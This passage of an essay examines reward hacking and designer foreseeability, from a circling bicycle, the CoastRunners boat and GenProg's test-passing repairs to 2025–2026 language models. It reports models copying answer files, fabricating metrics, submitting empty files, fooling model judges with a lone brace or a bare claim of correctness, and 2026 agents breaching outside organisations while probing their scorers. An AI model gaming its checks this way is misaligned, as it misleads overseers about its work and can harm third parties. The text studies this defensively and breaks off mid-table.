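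A year later, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) discussed a robot that was supposed to play soccer. It received a reward for touching the ball, and according to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides, explains that the rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring. If a touch earns 1 point and a goal earns 100, a robot that touches the ball twice a second earns 120 points a minute, more than it would get for a goal. The parcel arm that dipped one parcel over the rim was also collecting a small reward repeatedly.

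### Rewards that cancel out around a loop

Ng and colleagues found a way to reward progress without rewarding loops. The designer first gives every state s, meaning the complete situation at one moment, a number Φ(s), called its potential. More promising states get higher numbers. When the program moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the reward for the task, an added reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

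If there is no discounting, γ is 1 and the added reward is simply the change in potential. Over a journey through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the added rewards come to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. On a loop, the first and last states are the same, so the total is zero. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the potential to a topographic map. A walker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as they have descended, whatever route they took.

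For the bicycle on the grid, an obvious potential is the negative of the distance to the goal, so a position ten blocks away scores −10 and the goal scores 0.

| Step | Distance to the goal | Original reward | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 → 9 | +1 | +1 |
| East | 9 → 8 | +1 | +1 |
| South | 8 → 9 | 0 | −1 |
| West | 9 → 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Whole lap | 10 → 10 | +2 | 0 |

The only change needed in this example is to subtract a point for every step in the wrong direction. The direct ride still earns 10 points, so the program gets the same guidance as before.

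With discounting, the added rewards after n steps total γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ = 0.99, the first four-step lap earns about 0.39 points, but circling forever still earns no more than riding directly to the goal. As the laps continue, γⁿ approaches 0 and the total approaches −Φ(s₀), which is 10 points. The direct ride also earns 10, because the potential at the goal is 0, and it earns them sooner. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says the shaped rewards add up to the original rewards "plus a constant". Parr mentions that people sometimes leave the discount out of the formula. That would do little harm in this example, since endless circling would then be worth about 1 point and the direct ride about 9.6.

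Klassen goes through the general proof. Adding F lowers the long-run value of every action available in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward of any other form may make the wrong behaviour optimal unless one knows more about the environment.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) showed that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as using the potentials as the program's first guesses of how good each state is. This helps explain why a badly chosen potential can't create an exploit. The program corrects wrong guesses as it gains experience, but it has no reason to stop doing the wrong thing if it is rewarded for it.

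The theorem doesn't guarantee fast learning. *RECREG* (2026) tested two bonuses of this form in a small grid world. With one of the learning algorithms, one bonus disrupted training so badly that the program settled into the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward, while the other improved both safety and performance. Other kinds of bonus can also help. Laud trained a simulated two-legged walker with a bonus that was not based on potentials, and after 10,000 attempts it walked over 10 metres on average, compared with under 8 metres without the bonus.

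### Should they have seen the circles coming?

Randløv and Alstrøm could not have used a theorem from 1999, but they didn't need it. The calculation for four streets takes a minute, and they only had to ask what the bicycle would lose by riding away from the goal. Sims's 1994 swimming test had already guarded against circling, but he worked in computer graphics, so two reinforcement learning researchers may never have read about it.

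The abstract of the 1999 paper mentions "well-known 'bugs'" in reward shaping. The phrase may be only weak evidence that someone who made such a mistake a year earlier should have known better, because the bicycle itself may have helped make the bugs well known.

Borrowing the idea of shaping from psychology probably made the mistake easier to make. Parr's example of ordinary shaping is a dog learning to fetch slippers, rewarded first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, and so on. If the dog starts walking in and out of the closet for treats, its owner notices and stops giving them. Parr doubts that such constant adjustment is practical with robots and algorithms. A fixed reward function rewards the same step however often the program repeats it, so Randløv and Alstrøm needed a rule to do what the dog's owner does by common sense.

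Even so, a competent designer should have foreseen that the bicycle could collect its progress reward repeatedly without getting any closer to the goal. One extra line in the reward function would have prevented it. Nobody could have predicted that the circles would have a radius of 20 to 50 metres, but the extra line would have worked at any radius. The critic's case on foreseeability is stronger here than for any of the earlier exploits.

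The loss, however, was tiny, and the carelessness was brief. The circles appeared in the first experiments, and the two researchers recognised the mistake and described it in print. Laud adds that they tuned the bonus by hand to get the right trade-off between balance and direction, so the missing penalty was only one of several things they had to get right.

### A race with no reward for racing

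On 21 December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a similar exploit in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. The company had been training programs to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

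OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games for comparing learning systems. The reward was the game's own score. Clark and Amodei wrote that the team had expected a high score to go together with "the informal goal of finishing the race".

The program found a lagoon off the main route where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without needing to finish the race. Clark and Amodei add that nobody could score as much by completing the course normally.

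The Q*bert score was absurdly high, but the CoastRunners score, 20 per cent above the human average, was plausible for a good racing program. Anyone who saw only the table of results would have concluded that the program raced slightly better than people. A few seconds of video would have corrected that impression, and OpenAI did watch the program play before publishing.

It was harder to predict whether circling would raise the score for the boat than for the bicycle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a game lasts two minutes and a good racer hits 40 targets in that time. If the three targets in the lagoon reappear every 7.5 seconds, a circling boat completes 16 laps and hits 48. If they reappear every ten seconds, it hits only 36, and a program that maximises its score should race. The same reward function is therefore harmless or useless depending on how quickly the targets reappear,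 which the team may never have looked up.

However, a designer could have seen the danger without knowing the exact timing. It was enough to know that finishing the race earned no points and that the targets came back. Someone could have learned both from ten minutes of play, especially if they had tried to score without racing.

### What the theorem could not do for the boat

By 2016 the danger of loops had been described in print for 18 years. Klassen presented the theorem in a course at the University of Toronto on 24 November, four weeks before OpenAI published its post, and used the bicycle to show that the danger was real. In a smaller example on his slides, a bicycle loses 1 point for every step but gets a bonus of 3 for a step in the right direction. A step forward followed by a step back therefore earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat this indefinitely. With a potential,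 the step back loses 4 points instead of 1, so the pair loses 2.

Parr says that after the 1999 paper "everybody changed how they do shaping". That must be an exaggeration, given Laud's walker, but a specialist in 2016 had probably heard of the result.

The theorem would not have fixed the boat's behaviour, though. Under the theorem, adding a potential-based bonus to a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so if the original reward favours circling, circling will still be the best behaviour. OpenAI had added nothing to the game's score. For the theorem to help, the team would first have needed a reward for what it wanted.

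One candidate is to take away a point for every second until the boat finishes, and to add a potential equal to minus the remaining length of the course. For each lap of the lagoon, the boat would then earn no progress reward and lose several points for the time taken. Ng and colleagues had tested a version suited to a course with markers, in which a program had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Each new flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated number of steps in the journey, so on a 40-step journey it earned 8 points. A flag the program had already collected earned nothing more.

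Such a reward function requires the boat's position. The score was readily available, but it is unclear how easily OpenAI could have read the position from the game. This reward function might also have had loopholes. For example, if the course were a circuit, a boat that reversed over the starting line might count as having finished.

The post briefly mentions designing reward functions carefully but concentrates on three lines of research. A program could learn from demonstrations by copying people, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could also rate its attempts, and the post suggests that a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Or the program could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish it.

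Clark and Amodei acknowledge that these methods may fail as well. In their example, a program trains on many racing games where driving off the road carries only a small penalty, and wrongly learns to treat it as minor in a new setting where the stakes are higher. Most of these methods were still research in 2016, so leaving them out can't count as negligence. The exception is a little human feedback, which at its simplest means having someone watch the boat for a minute and reject its behavior.

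### Six months' notice

Amodei himself had warned about this kind of problem half a year before the post. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five practical research problems connected with accidents in machine learning. One was "avoiding reward hacking", which the paper classed among the problems that come from having the wrong objective function. OpenAI also knew of the paper, since its co-author John Schulman worked there at the time.

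The warning was also public. Olah's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) announced the paper on 22 June, and on 31 August Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute published an interview about it with Amodei and Seth Baum (*Transcript*, 2016). Clark and Amodei's post on the boat refers readers to the same paper for a longer discussion of the issue, so they regarded the boat as an example of something Amodei had already described.

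The boat closely fits the paper's definition of an accident, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes as a case where a designer had in mind "a certain (perhaps informally specified) objective or task", but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. In CoastRunners, the informal objective was to finish the race. The only missing element is harm, since the post calls the behaviour harmless and amusing.

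The paper's warning was better notice than Sims or the Freiburg team had, but it was general. A team can know that reward hacking exists without knowing which of its games has the problem. Writing the paper also did not make its co-authors responsible for every reward function in the company. Clark and Amodei write "we" throughout, and it is unclear who put CoastRunners into the benchmark or whether that person had read the warning. Under the objective standard this matters little, because a competent person in that job at OpenAI should have known of the warning.

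How the team should have responded to the notice depends on what it was going to do anyway. Suppose it takes half an hour to play a game and look for ways to score without doing what the game is about, and one game in twenty has a serious problem. If nobody notices the problem, engineers will spend 40 hours improving their algorithms against a misleading test. The expected loss from skipping the check is two hours, so the half-hour is well spent. But if somebody will watch every trained program anyway, a bad game wastes only the training run, say four hours. The expected loss is then 12 minutes, less time than the check takes, so it is reasonable to train first and look afterwards, as OpenAI appears to have done.

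OpenAI may even have gained from the exploit. Olah had complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk was hypothetical and speculative. Six months later, OpenAI had a video of a burning boat going in circles, which illustrated the problem better than most arguments could.

### Everybody used the score

The best excuse for the assumption is that game scores were the normal choice, one most competent researchers would have made in 2016. The Freiburg team used them for Atari games, and so did the competing OpenAI method. *How to Train Robots with RL*, a guide for people moving into robotics, contrasts robots with video game agents, which readily receive a score or reward.

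Since *The T.J. Hooper*, courts have treated common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the practice had been tested against the same danger before. In many arcade games, players are trying to maximise the score, so a program that scores highly is playing well by definition, even if its style is odd. We can therefore learn little from a long record of using score as the reward in such games about how it would work in a race, where players care about finishing first and points are an extra.

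The score in CoastRunners was also designed for people. A human player knows that the aim is to race and would soon get bored circling in a lagoon, so the game's makers had little reason to prevent it. A learning program does not know the aim and does not get bored. The factory with the cyanide bath used covers that a reputable maker had supplied for that purpose, whereas OpenAI used the game score as a training reward, which nobody had designed it to be.

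Common practice therefore partly excuses the mistake. The assumption was understandable, and a typical researcher working under it probably wouldn't have predicted that the boat would circle in the lagoon. But once the team had decided to use the game as a test of racing, common practice didn't excuse them from asking whether points and racing went together in it. A team that only wanted to know how well an algorithm can raise a score would not have made a mistake by using the game.

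### Who gets the blame in print

According to OpenAI, the game's makers wrote the scoring rule and OpenAI chose it as a reward. OpenAI was therefore the designer. The makers had no part in the training run, and their rule had worked well enough for the players they wrote it for.

No outside critic seems to have called the boat a plain error in print. OpenAI itself used the harshest words, describing a failure "where you misspecify your reward function" in its post and calling the reward function faulty in the title. The paper from June is just as direct about the general case. A passage from it, quoted in the blog summary *Concrete problems in AI safety* (2017), groups specifying the wrong objective function with "other machine learning related errors".

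Later writers have mostly discussed the boat without blaming anyone. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), a teaching text, uses it to introduce cases "when AI systems exploit reward designs in unintended ways" and asks students how to detect and prevent them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, lists the main cause as "AI" and the intent as unintentional. The entry is weak evidence of a considered judgement, because it also places the event after deployment, although the boat never left OpenAI's experiments.

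Blaming the program makes little sense when it had no access to the goal it missed. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tested two standard learning algorithms in small environments where the researchers judged success by a rule the algorithms had no access to. Both learned to collect the reward they were given quite well but scored poorly by the hidden rule. The paper says this failure "is to be expected", because the algorithms had no mechanism for dealing with the problem. The paper appeared eleven months after the post on the boat, which suggests that specialists quickly came to expect such results.

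*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper by Skalse, Howe and colleagues that opens with the boat, offers a more mathematical defence of the designer. In the paper's terms, two reward functions are unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the score on one while lowering it on the other. If a program may choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions that rank behaviour differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, which would make it useless for training. Almost any stand-in for the real goal is therefore hackable in principle. But the result doesn't show that training will find the bad behaviour, or that finding it beforehand takes much effort, and in CoastRunners somebody would have found it after playing the game for ten minutes.

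Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind give a different account in their survey. They say the boat received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and that this changed the best behaviour from racing to circling because the reward was not based on potentials. That suggests somebody had started with a sound reward for finishing and then added a careless bonus. If so, the theorem would have applied directly, and the designer would have overlooked a remedy that was 17 years old. OpenAI's post describes no such bonus. By that account, the team adopted a score somebody else had designed without checking what it rewarded, which is a smaller mistake.

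## Programs that passed the tests without doing the work

The makers of CoastRunners wrote its score for human players, and OpenAI borrowed it as a training reward. Researchers in automated program repair, who try to make software fix other software, have borrowed tests in the same way. A test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. Programmers write tests to catch honest mistakes, but these researchers use them as a fitness function, giving a candidate repair a higher score the more tests it passes.

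### How GenProg repairs a program

Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, introduced GenProg, the best-known early system. Its user supplies a faulty program, a few tests that the program already passes, and a test that it fails because of the bug. GenProg makes 40 variants of the program by deleting statements, swapping them, or inserting copies of statements from elsewhere in the same program. It never invents a statement, on the theory that a program with a missing check probably contains a similar check somewhere else. Most changes fall on lines that the program runs during the failing test and skips during the others. GenProg scores each variant, breeds from the best, and stops when one passes every test or after ten generations. The score is

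fitness = (old tests passed) + 10 × (bug tests passed).

With five old tests and one for the bug, the faulty original scores 5 and a complete repair scores 15.

Weimer and colleagues illustrate the method with a short program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 0 and 55, it prints the right answer and then runs forever. One variant in their paper prints the second number and stops. This fixes the endless loop, but for 1071 and 1029 it prints 1029 instead of 21. Even if this variant failed all five old tests, it would score 10, twice as much as the original, so the search would favour it for breeding. Failing those tests would only stop GenProg from accepting it as the finished repair.

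GenProg repaired all ten C programs in that first study, about 63,000 lines in total, and a successful run took around three minutes on average. One program was a web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data such as completed forms. GenProg closed the hole and kept POST requests working when the existing tests included one, but it disabled them altogether when the team left that test out. Weimer and colleagues wrote that their technique "aggressively prunes functionality" unless a test protects it.

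The GenProg team presents the missing test as a planned experiment. But Weimer (2013) lists it under GenProg's "Day 1", among the lessons learned, in the slides for a later lecture, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, so the team may have been surprised first and run the experiment afterwards. Either way, by 2009 the team had told readers in print what kind of exploit to expect.

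### A sorting program that sorted nothing

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, tried GenProg on a program that sometimes sorted numbers wrongly. The laboratory's tests checked whether the output was in order. According to Lehman and colleagues, GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted.

A list is in order if no item is larger than the one after it. An empty list has no items, so it passes automatically. A correct sort must also return the same items that it received, each as often as it occurred. For the input 3, 1, 2, several outputs meet one condition and fail the other:

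| Output | In order? | Same number of items? | Same items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty list | Yes | No | No |
| 7 | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2, 1, 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

Counting the items would have caught the empty list, but not a program that prints the smallest number three times. Checking that the output contains the same items as the input catches both, and takes a few lines of code.

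The second condition appears in Donald Knuth's standard 1973 textbook on sorting, which defines the task as finding a rearrangement of the given items that puts them in order. It is unclear whether testers around 2010 normally checked for it when they tested a sort by its properties. But the simplest kind of test, which compares the output with a known right answer, covers both conditions, and the GenProg team's own test for the greatest common divisor worked that way. Checking only the order lets the tester use any number of random lists without preparing answers, which is a sensible reason to do it if another test covers the second condition.

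Lehman and colleagues point out that people write tests with human programmers in mind. A programmer repairing a sort is very unlikely to submit one that prints nothing, so the missing check poses little risk with human repairs. GenProg might stop a program from printing anything by deleting one statement, whereas a correct repair may need the right statement in the right place. In the Hand formula, the probability P rose sharply when GenProg replaced the human programmer, while the burden B stayed at a few lines of code.

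The laboratory chose the tests, so it was the designer. It also had warning, since anyone evaluating GenProg should have read the 2009 paper. The case that it should have foreseen the problem is about as strong as the case against the designers of the bicycle that rode in circles. It is less clear that the laboratory lost anything, because it wanted to know how well GenProg worked, and learning that weak tests produce worthless repairs was part of the answer. Weimer adds that more tests led to a better repair.

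He also recommends asking whether a test that will guide a repair would accept an empty program, a program that never stops, or one that always crashes. Trying an empty program takes a minute and would have exposed the flaw in the sorting test, without anybody having to guess what GenProg would do.

### Deleted answers and endless sleep

In another project, candidate programs scored higher the closer their output came to the correct outputs, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared. According to Lehman and colleagues, inspection showed that these programs were still broken. One candidate had deleted those files when it ran. With nothing left to compare, the scoring program gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

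The GenProg team had foreseen part of this. In 2009 Weimer and colleagues warned that a program which removes a temporary file might evolve into one that deletes every file on the machine. They advised running candidate programs in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer isolated from the real one, or in something similar. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer followed this advice in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (2010). Lehman and colleagues cite that paper for the story of the deleted files, but it doesn't mention the incident. Schulte and colleagues acknowledge only that a repair could damage behaviour that no test covers, and add that this had not been a problem in practice.

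The team expected deleted files to endanger the computer but apparently not the score. A defender could compare this with *The Wagon Mound*, where the charterers could expect their oil to foul a slipway but not to burn. The comparison looks weaker once a critic names a precaution. A virtual machine protects the computer but leaves the answers exposed if they are inside it. Keeping the answers outside, or making them read-only, protects them whatever the reason for the deletion. Counting a missing file as a failed test would also protect the score. Each of these fixes takes minutes, and the team already knew that candidates could delete files, so a critic can fairly say that someone should have thought of one. But researchers looked into the suspicious scores before relying on them, so the exploit wasted little more than computing time.

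GenProg's third exploit got around a limit on processor time, which one fitness function imposed because random changes often produce endless loops. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program does no computing, so its processor time stays near zero however long it runs.

The obvious remedy is to limit elapsed time as well as processor time. Weimer and colleagues had called limits on running time standard practice in testing, and Schulte and colleagues gave every test eight seconds. The designer may have had a good reason for choosing processor time, which doesn't penalise a sound program for running on a busy machine. But experienced programmers know that the two measures differ, and using both limits would have taken one more line of code. A program that never finishes is also easy to notice, because the experiment stops making progress.

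Weimer describes another case, in which two pieces of testing software differed in how they decoded the number that a finished program returns to the operating system. One belonged to PHP, a programming language for websites, and the other connected PHP's tests to GenProg. As a result, a program that always crashed counted as passing, and GenProg produced one. Weimer asked his audience whose "fault" or "responsibility" this would be if it happened at a company. The best answer is whoever connected the two, because that person could have run a crashing program through the combined system and checked whether it passed.

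### Fifty-five repairs, two of them correct

These exploits amused people and did little harm, but GenProg's published successes caused more trouble. In 2012, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs for $8 each.

Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked those repairs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported repairs gave the right output even for the inputs in GenProg's own tests. Some of the tests checked only the exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, and a program that quits immediately can still return 0, the code for success. Qi and colleagues call such a check a weak proxy, and the sorting test that checked only order was another.

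That left 18 bugs with repairs that actually passed the tests, and only 2 of those bugs had a correct repair. The 55 repairs cost $8 each, or about $220 for each correct one.

Most of the rest had lost some functionality, as the web server had. Of the 110 individual repairs that passed, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. Some created new security holes. To show how little the search had contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that only removes functionality. It found repairs that passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, compared with GenProg's 18 and 2. When the researchers corrected the tests and added new ones to expose the bad repairs, GenProg found no repairs. Better tests would have prevented the false successes, but they would have left GenProg with almost no successes.

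Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, studied the same weakness as overfitting, which means doing well on the examples used in training and badly on new ones. They ran repair tools on programs that students had written for an introductory course, using one set of tests for each assignment to guide the repair and a second, independent set to evaluate it. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break passing tests as to fix failing ones. Novice programmers also overfit, and the tools did no worse than they did.

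GenProg's four original developers later defended their early work in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). They argue that there were no norms for judging repairs at the time, that tests are always incomplete, and that today's usual standard of comparing a repair with the developer's own fix is probably too strict. Some deletions are harmless. For example, one GenProg repair limited a server to request tags no higher than 127, and the server had only 30 tags. However, the developers also say that relying on tests alone was controversial from the start, so they had heard the objection.

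The defence works reasonably well for the 16 bugs whose repairs passed the tests but were still wrong. It doesn't cover the other 37, because those repairs failed by GenProg's own standard. Comparing the programs' outputs with the expected ones would have revealed this, and that check required no new norm. The score alone was a reason to look, since the team knew that GenProg tended to remove code. Other researchers later cited the 55 repairs as fact. Of the exploits discussed so far, this is the clearest breach of the duty to inspect.

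The GenProg team deserves credit for publishing its patches and tools, which made the audit possible. Qi and colleagues repeatedly asked for a rival system's patches and never got them. Claire Le Goues, one of GenProg's developers, also co-wrote the study of overfitting. Such audits were not routine. In a talk with the same title as the 2015 audit, Long recalls that the paper was meant to introduce a new repair algorithm until reviewers' comments turned it into a study of old ones.

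### Language models that can read the tests

Large language models learn from huge amounts of text and can write programs. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where passing the tests earns the reward. GenProg's fitness function also rewarded passing tests, but a language model is far more capable of searching for programs that pass. GenProg rearranged lines blindly, while a language model can read the task, the tests and sometimes the program that marks its work.

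In March 2025 OpenAI reported that one of its models had learned during training to end programs before all the tests had run. This closely resembles the exit codes of 2012. The same year METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported reward exploits by OpenAI's o3 and similar behaviour by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often models do this when an honest solution is available. Each of 13 models received a simulated workspace, the usual programming tools, a written task and 15 minutes to complete it. The four kinds of task were processing data, investigating server logs, speeding up programs, and reconstructing lost records. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. Thaman recorded every command a model ran and every file it opened, and scored honesty separately from correctness, so a right answer could still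 count as an exploit.

In one task, o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain entries, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It listed the files in the workspace, found one that already contained the answers, and copied them in two steps. In another, DeepSeek's R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a statistical model. Like the sorting test, the checking program could be passed without doing the work, because it looked only for three numbers and a model file. R1-Zero read the program, made up plausible numbers, and submitted an empty file.

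The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share a design and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent, and the gap appeared in all four families of tasks. Thaman treats this as strong evidence that exploits are associated with reinforcement learning, but not as proof that it causes them, because the two models' later training differed in other ways.

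He also made the tasks harder without adding loopholes, with more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks. The median honest solution grew from 12 steps to 23, and none of the 13 exploit rates fell.

| Model | Exploit rate on standard tasks | Exploit rate on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
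| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The small increases for the two models at the top could be due to chance, and all 13 models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. Given the general pattern, though, a designer who sees no exploits on easy tasks has little reason to expect none on difficult ones.

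### What hardening costs

Thaman then hardened the environment by removing files that the model did not need, protecting the marking program, making it reject incomplete answers, varying the intermediate results, and checking each step of the work. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of cases, while the share of tasks that the models solved barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. The starting figure of 6.5 per cent is higher than the simple average of the 13 models' overall rates, about 4.6 per cent, so it probably includes longer or harder tasks.

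Each run cost between $5 and $50. Hardening would prevent about 57 exploits in 1,000 runs. At $50 each, those runs would have wasted $2,850 in fees, enough to pay for a few days of programming. The loss is much larger if a company uses the scores to decide whether a model is good or safe enough to release.

METR ran into this problem in June 2026 while trying to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the hours a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. The result ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. The higher figure alone would have made the model seem about 25 times as capable as the lower one alone. METR examined the attempts and reported the whole range, as a careful evaluator should.

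Thaman's unhardened environment kept the marking scripts and some of the answers where the model could reach them. He says this is common in public benchmarks and that the remedies are straightforward but rarely used. Many evaluators were still leaving answer files accessible years after a GenProg candidate deleted them. Learned Hand described a similar lag when he said that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a cheap and available device.

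### When everybody knows about the hazard

The broadest description of the parcel arm's exploit, that the system scored highly without doing the task, pointed to no particular precaution. For coding models, hiding the answers, protecting the marking program and testing on fresh examples now guard against a whole class of exploits, including tricks nobody has thought of. A critic can therefore fairly describe the danger much more broadly than in 1994.

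Given GenProg's history, the bicycle, the boat and the reports of 2025, a designer in 2026 also can't claim not to know that a system trained to pass tests may learn to pass them without doing the work. Even if the designer could not have forecast the particular trick before training, they should have expected one of this kind.

That doesn't make designers liable for every exploit. In Thaman's hardened environment, 0.8 per cent of cases still contained one, and he expects further hardening to bring smaller gains as models find subtler methods. A designer who took the standard precautions and read a sample of the logs has a good defence for what remains. Reading the models' written reasoning takes little effort and helps, since 72 per cent of the exploits came with an explicit justification where the reasoning was visible. But a designer who read only the reasoning would have missed the other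 28 per cent. Designers' conduct after finding an exploit matters too, because continuing to publish scores from a test they know has a loophole is a new decision.

The consequences became more serious in 2026, when AI agents under test reached other organisations' computer systems. The developers' explanations mostly concerned precautions. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfigured evaluations. Meta also cited misconfiguration for an incident of its own.

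A developer that blames a misconfiguration implies that it meant to keep the agent inside a boundary, and so had foreseen that the agent might leave. Its fault then depends on whether anyone checked the boundary before the test began. Suppose, with invented figures, that the check costs $100, that one evaluation in a hundred has a faulty boundary, that an agent crosses a faulty boundary one time in ten, and that a breach costs an outside company $1 million. The expected loss per evaluation is then $1,000, ten times the cost of the check. On these figures, skipping the check would be negligent, and unlike the loss from a wasted training run, this loss would fall on people who had no part in the experiment.

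In OpenAI's case in the same month, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have been mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If METR is right, the attack belongs with the exploits of coding tests, although it did far more damage. Few people could have predicted how the agents would carry it out, but an agent's interest in its own scorer was a well-documented hazard by then. A developer running such a test had every reason to make sure that the agents could not act on that interest on somebody else's computers.

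## Loopholes predicted before training began

Even when a hazard is well documented, it can be unclear which loophole a system will use, and critics usually identify it only after the event. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) of Columbia University recorded which flaw they expected a language model to exploit first before they trained it, so hindsight could not affect the predictions. This is close to the blind test that would settle whether an exploit was foreseeable, except that a formula made the predictions instead of engineers.

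### Fourteen empty answers

When a simple rule can't check an answer, developers often use a second language model as a judge. The judge compares the answer with a reference answer, and the model in training earns the reward if the judge accepts it. Some judges accept answers that contain only an opening brace, the words "Thought process:", or an assertion that the answer is correct.

Of the 14 such patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied, 13 came from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), in which Huang and colleagues had used them to test judges. A model had discovered two of these, empty symbols and gibberish, during its training, and Huang's team added the others to widen the test. Anyone who used a model as a judge in 2026 therefore had a public list of patterns to test it with.

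The model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and was trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Each run lasted 300 steps, and at each step the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. The judge's verdict was the only reward. The researchers used a separate rule-based checker, which had no effect on training, to identify undeserved rewards.

### Exposure

A loophole affects training only if the model tries it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two rates in a quantity they call exposure, the expected number of rewarded responses per step:

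exposure = responses per step × rate at which the model produces the pattern × rate at which the judge accepts it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of the model's responses are a lone brace, which the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time. Another 0.5 per cent are bare claims to be correct, which it accepts 90 per cent of the time. The exposures are

brace: 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3.1

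claim: 256 × 0.005 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2

The model will probably exploit the brace before the claim, even though the claim is the judge's worse flaw. Someone who had tested only the judge would have predicted that the model would exploit the claim first.

The researchers measured the acceptance rates by showing each judge an example of every pattern on 471 problems, and the production rates by sampling 4,000 responses from the model before training.

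On its own, the model produced one of the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 such responses per step. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by first training the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with empty ones. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages across three versions of the model. This way, how often the model produced a pattern did not depend on how readily the judge accepted it.

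### Twelve out of twelve

The main experiment had 36 runs and seven judges. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once undeserved rewards for it had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests. This happened in 12 runs, and in each of them the first pattern the model exploited was the one with the highest exposure. In five of those runs, that pattern was neither the one the model produced most often nor the one the judge accepted most often.

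Those 12 runs started from only three planted models, so they are not fully independent. Ten further runs were a stricter test. In four of them, a rule rejected one of the patterns, to imitate a patch. In the other six, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples.

| Runs with an exploit | Number | Correct using exposure | Correct using the judge's acceptance rate | Correct using the model's production rate |
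|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| One pattern blocked | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
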